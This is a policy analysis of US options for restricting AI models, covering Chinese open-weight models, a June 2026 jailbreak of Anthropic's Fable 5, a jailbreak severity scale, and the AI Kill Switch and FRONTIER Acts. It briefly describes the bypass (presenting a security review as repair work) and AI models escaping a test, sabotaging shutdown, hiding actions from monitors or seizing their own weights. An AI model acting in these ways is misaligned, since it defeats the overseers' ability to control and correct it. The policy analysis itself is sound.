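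**Trade blacklisting.** The Entity List names companies that Americans may not export to without a licence. It restricts what a company may receive from the United States, so it is a poor tool for controlling what the company gives away. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, but anyone can download its weights, and the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. Axios reports that the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to the list, but Z.ai's case suggests that this would not cut off American access to their models.

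In June the government was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, partly to avoid worsening relations with China, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), reports that by mid-October the government had not listed anyone over distillation either.

**Bans on federal use.** A ban on buying or running a model protects the agencies that obey it. The government can extend it to suppliers through their contracts, but the ban doesn't cover other private companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of Cursor, which used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. An agency could also unknowingly buy a product that contains a renamed Chinese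 model, so the ban would only work if suppliers had to declare which models they use.

The committees compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. The comparison is fair about tracing, since software is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. Replacing a model probably costs less than the comparison suggests, because no one has to remove physical equipment, though the committees say it can take months of work.

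All these bans would have drawbacks. A letter from 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Some of these companies profit from cheap models, but cybersecurity defenders use them too, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios (in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*) that Chinese models will be an attractive backup for some purposes. A hospital worried about losing its hosted model might well keep a downloaded one in reserve, because no government can switch off a downloaded model.

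The evidence for a ban can also come late. While officials were debating a ban in July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Mythos 5 by November. Banning K3 on cyber grounds would have been premature, and a ban on K3.1 Pro would have come after people had downloaded it.

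**Hardening likely targets** is the only measure that works against an attacker whose copy nobody can find. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American hosting ban would not have stopped an attacker who ran the model elsewhere, but patched software and well-separated networks might have. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan in June that governments should concentrate on such defenses instead of policing models. Jenkins sells this protection, but his advice is sound for any model whose weights are public.

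Hardening systems takes time, and organizations have little of it once a capable model appears. Agencies such as CISA could start warning banks, hospitals and utilities when a developer launches the hosted version, instead of waiting for the release of the weights. With Kimi K3, that would have given them eleven extra days.

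## Who should decide on a recall, on what evidence and with what appeal?

Anthropic and the US government never agreed on how serious the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic proposed a scale in July, after the model returned. Later that month, members of Congress introduced bills that would settle who may stop a model and how its developer could appeal, but none has become law.

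### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an early draft that the company is developing with its Glasswing partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor gives a jailbreak points on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
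- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It gets full points if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be.

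The total number of points determines the jailbreak's level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, that would have been a serious jailbreak. If a jailbroken model found it today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner detects it.

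The total sets the minimum level. An assessor may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or one of its outputs is dangerous enough by itself. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor may also raise the level of a jailbreak that scored zero on capability gain.

### Two scores for the June report

The two sides' accounts of the Amazon report lead to opposite ends of the scale. The scores below are rough estimates:

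| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because other public models could do the same tasks | Near the top, because the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking skills |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, because rewording a request was enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Unclear |
| Level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

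The draft could support either a low or a high score for discoverability. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and Amazon had told only Anthropic and the government. But the technique was to present a security review as ordinary repair work, which other people could easily have thought of.

The two sides mostly agree on the other axes. The bypass worked on more than one flaw, so its breadth was above zero, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. The level therefore depends almost entirely on what attackers could already do without Fable 5.

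Anthropic's tests only partly answer that question. They showed that other models could repeat what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. But the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted, so the results are weak evidence about harder targets. A fuller test would use the same rewording to ask Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can find. If it found some, the capability gain would be well above zero, even though everything in Amazon's report was harmless. Neither side's public account describes such a test.

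Anthropic also has an interest in the design, since its own tests and the zero rule together clear Fable 5. The rule against lowering a score limits the company's discretion but matters little if the company also does the scoring. Claude rated software flaws as severe much more often than maintainers did, which made Anthropic's search for flaws look more valuable. With jailbreaks, the company benefits from low ratings instead. An outside body such as CAISI should at least measure what other models can do.

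Another drawback of the zero rule is that jailbreaks of a company's models become less severe on the scale whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. If five companies each released a dangerous model, each could point to the other four to claim a zero. Anthropic could fairly reply that recalling one of the five would protect nobody, but that is a reason to consider all five together rather than give each a zero.

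### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, so drafting had begun before the disclosure.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices, to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering, suspend individual accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down.

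The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
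- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, or other structured testing.

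Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company then has to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress on its reasons for the order.

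A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order costs up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that ignored an order for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, could owe $360 million.

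The bill does not limit how long an order lasts or set a test for lifting it. It also does not require the secretary to give the company the reasons that go to Congress. A developer could therefore have two days to contest a finding it had never seen, the same problem that made the June letter so hard to answer.

### Would the bill have applied in June?

The sponsors cited the June shutdown when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill would probably not have applied to that shutdown, for three reasons.

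Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing Fable 5, and the bill excludes structured testing. Even outside a test, a model that obeys a user who hides their purpose is not clearly pursuing its own goal. The government could argue that the developer never intended the result, but by that standard every successful jailbreak would be a loss of control.

The revenue threshold is also a problem. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not cover a new model until the January after it earned $500 million. By then, an open-weight model might have caught up with it. The department might be able to fix this by rule, since it could count all of a company's models as one system and must update the definitions every year.

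The bill may not cover OpenAI's incident either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Excluding tests has a purpose, because developers might test less thoroughly if a bad result could lead to a shutdown. But a better exclusion would end as soon as a model under test reached somebody else's computers. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that the same incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek containment language in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

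The trigger is too broad in other respects. If a model hides one trivial action from a monitor during ordinary use, the secretary has grounds for an order. The proportionality requirement should rule out a complete shutdown in such a case, but the secretary decides what is proportionate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Most of it deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 comes close to a full recall procedure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of revenue.

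The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if it has not yet caused any harm. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

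The procedure has two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. **Final order.** The secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lapses after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

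Both kinds of order must describe the risk, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any repair that would remove the danger. In June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic without explaining what was wrong or what would satisfy the government. An order can also apply to particular users or uses, so the secretary could let vetted defenders keep using a model while taking it from everyone else.

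A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. If it does, it sees all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The decision is due within 30 days of the request. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome.

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The actual suspension ended on 30 June, so even this bill would not have given Anthropic a ruling on the evidence before then, though the company would at least have known the conditions for lifting the order.

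After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge reviews whether the secretary acted reasonably on the record and does not decide afresh how dangerous the model is. Suing does not suspend the order. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so deliberately can go to prison for up to ten years.

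Whether the June bypass would have met the bill's definition of risk depends, as with Anthropic's scale, on what counts as already available. The definition covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have pointed to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A competitor's chatbot would not count for that exclusion, so Anthropic would have had to point to scanners or published guides. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's plain-language *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves out the qualification about foundation models.

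The exclusion is stricter than Anthropic's scale and prevents developers from using one another's models as an excuse, but the government could then withdraw a model for giving help that anyone can get from a rival's model. Congress should choose one baseline, because under the current bill each side could cite the clause it prefers.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's best protection against another improvised letter, but a future secretary could give the same reason Lutnick gave in June, that foreign military intelligence might get the models, and argue that section 8 does not apply. The developer could sue, but without the government's files it would be hard to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

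The bill creates an under secretary for AI security to advise on these orders. The secretary appoints the under secretary and can ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up an office with so many duties. Some evidence would come from outside the government. The largest developers must hire licensed auditors, who have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

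*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would learn about many incidents under the bill but could act only on very large ones. For example, a developer must report a loss of control even if it harms nobody, but the secretary cannot restrict the model unless there is also a catastrophic risk. The high threshold makes sense for a complete shutdown but is harder to defend for a milder step, such as a one-week cap on how many prompts each user can send.

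### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what ground | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | In House committees; sponsors are revising it |
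| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody, as its supporters describe it | None | Not applicable | Introduced, not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by banning whole types of system | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September, not enacted |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current term ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, Broadband Breakfast reports, so the bill will have a prominent sponsor when they take control of the House. But Congress has moved slowly, and none of the eleven other AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

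LegiScan lists six sponsors for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three from each party. The main obstacle may be the section that stops states from imposing their own reporting and audit duties on developers. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 19 November Trahan's office outlined a revision that would keep stricter state laws, but the sponsors had not published the new text by the end of the month.

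Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to an op-ed on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress. These reports would provide evidence to whoever decides on a recall. At present, officials may hear of a fault only because an investor in the company happens to mention it.

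The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would settle the question in advance by outlawing a whole class of systems. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise AI already in use. If so, the bill would amount to a mass recall without a finding about any particular model.

In the Senate, opponents blocked a safety-review bill on 29 September. A July bill from Senator Mark Warner (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. This definition would include a small, cheap model with dangerous skills, which the House bills' cost and computing thresholds would not cover. The disadvantage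 is that a developer may not know how officials will judge a model's skills, whereas it can easily add up its computing costs.

### Amodei's and Conner's proposals

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants outside experts to test models and the government to have the power to block those that fail, with safeguards against favouritism. The decision would then depend on a test instead of a phone call between executives and officials. The proposal also suits Anthropic, which already does a lot of testing and could meet the requirement more easily than a small competitor. But Amodei proposed it before the June order, and the company did not drop it afterwards.

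Testing before release would not have prevented the June dispute. Outside testers had already tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still found a way past some of them within days. A power to block models therefore has to cover those already in use, and officials need a way to check a new report of a bypass within hours.

Adam Conner calls the current review scheme de facto licensing and would give the government a temporary power to block a model. Officials would have to disclose how they used it, courts could review their decisions, and Congress could override them. His proposal responds to the danger that an administration will reward friends and punish critics. A developer cannot easily prove such a motive in court, but officials are less likely to act on it if they have to publish their reasons.

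The congressional override is probably the weakest of Conner's safeguards. Congress would struggle to overturn a three-week suspension before it ended, and the president could veto an ordinary bill. The override would be more useful against an order that officials kept renewing. An expiry date gives better protection, because the order ends unless officials justify it again.

### Is a shutdown mechanism itself dangerous?

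One objection is that a mechanism for shutting down a widely used model is an attractive target. An attacker who gained control of the mechanism could cut off hospitals and network defenders from the model when they most needed it. Someone might also forge a government order and trick a night-shift employee into obeying it.

However, the developer of a hosted model can already shut it down, as the June shutdown showed. The Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company and let the secretary give orders, which is safer than putting a switch in a government office. The company would still need ordinary precautions, such as requiring two employees to approve a shutdown and calling a known number to confirm that an order is real.

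The objection about concentrated power is more serious. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss, could shut down a model that millions of people use. An administration that disliked a company or its model's answers might find one past case of the model evading a monitor and call it a covered incident.

Supporters can reply that the government already acts as if it had this power, and with fewer limits. That is a good argument for a law that replaces the existing power. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this, but the Kill Switch Act does not restrict the Commerce Department's use of export controls. If Congress passed only the Kill Switch Act, a developer could face orders from two departments under different rules, and officials could choose whichever rules were easier to satisfy.

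Mandatory shutdowns might also discourage honesty, because a company that must report an incident within 15 days, and could lose its product as a result, has a reason not to look hard for incidents. The Kill Switch Act reduces this problem by keeping reports confidential and by counting voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when the department sets a fine. A more direct solution would be to presume that a company will not receive a shutdown order if it reports a fault and pauses the model itself.

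### Choices a procedure must settle

The standard of proof should rise with the length of time the model will be offline. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running over a weekend would do ten times as much harm as wrongly pausing a safe one. A weekend's pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If wrongly suspending a safe model would do as much harm as leaving a dangerous one running, which is more plausible after several weeks, the chance has to be above 50%. By then officials have also had time to test the model, so they have less reason to rely on a guess.

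The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern by requiring more evidence for a final order than for a provisional one. But it doesn't define "adequate evidence", so the parties would spend part of a 30-day hearing arguing about what it means. The usual standard in American civil cases, "more likely than not", would be clearer for any order lasting longer than a few weeks. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard beyond the secretary's determination.

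Forty-five days is also long for a first order, since it is nearly a third of vetted defenders' five-month lead. An order that lapsed after ten days would have given officials time to run Amazon's requests on other models and to hear from Anthropic. If the danger was real, they could then have renewed the order with written reasons.

The developer needs the technical details at once to fix the fault, but the public can wait until the fix is ready, since a published jailbreak helps attackers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that asks for a hearing gets everything the secretary relied on, and the secretary must publish final orders, with redactions. The secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, so one could take effect and end without customers ever learning the reason. The hearing clause makes no exception for classified evidence, but the government would probably resist handing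 over the NSA's secret benchmark if a finding relied on it. One solution is to let company lawyers with security clearances see the benchmark.

Neither House bill requires the secretary to check whether a competitor's model has the same fault. Requiring this check would make favouritism harder and improve the decision. If three other models give attackers the same help, officials have to restrict all four, explain why one is different, or accept that a recall would achieve little. They could still pause the first model while they tested the others.

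The last choice is what the developer must do to get its model back. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to lift an order once the developer meets the stated conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and to answer a request within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent. The wording of the conditions also matters. In June, officials reportedly began by asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass. If they had instead specified in the first letter how often a new classifier must block Amazon's technique in a test run by CAISI, Anthropic could have started work on the classifier the same night.
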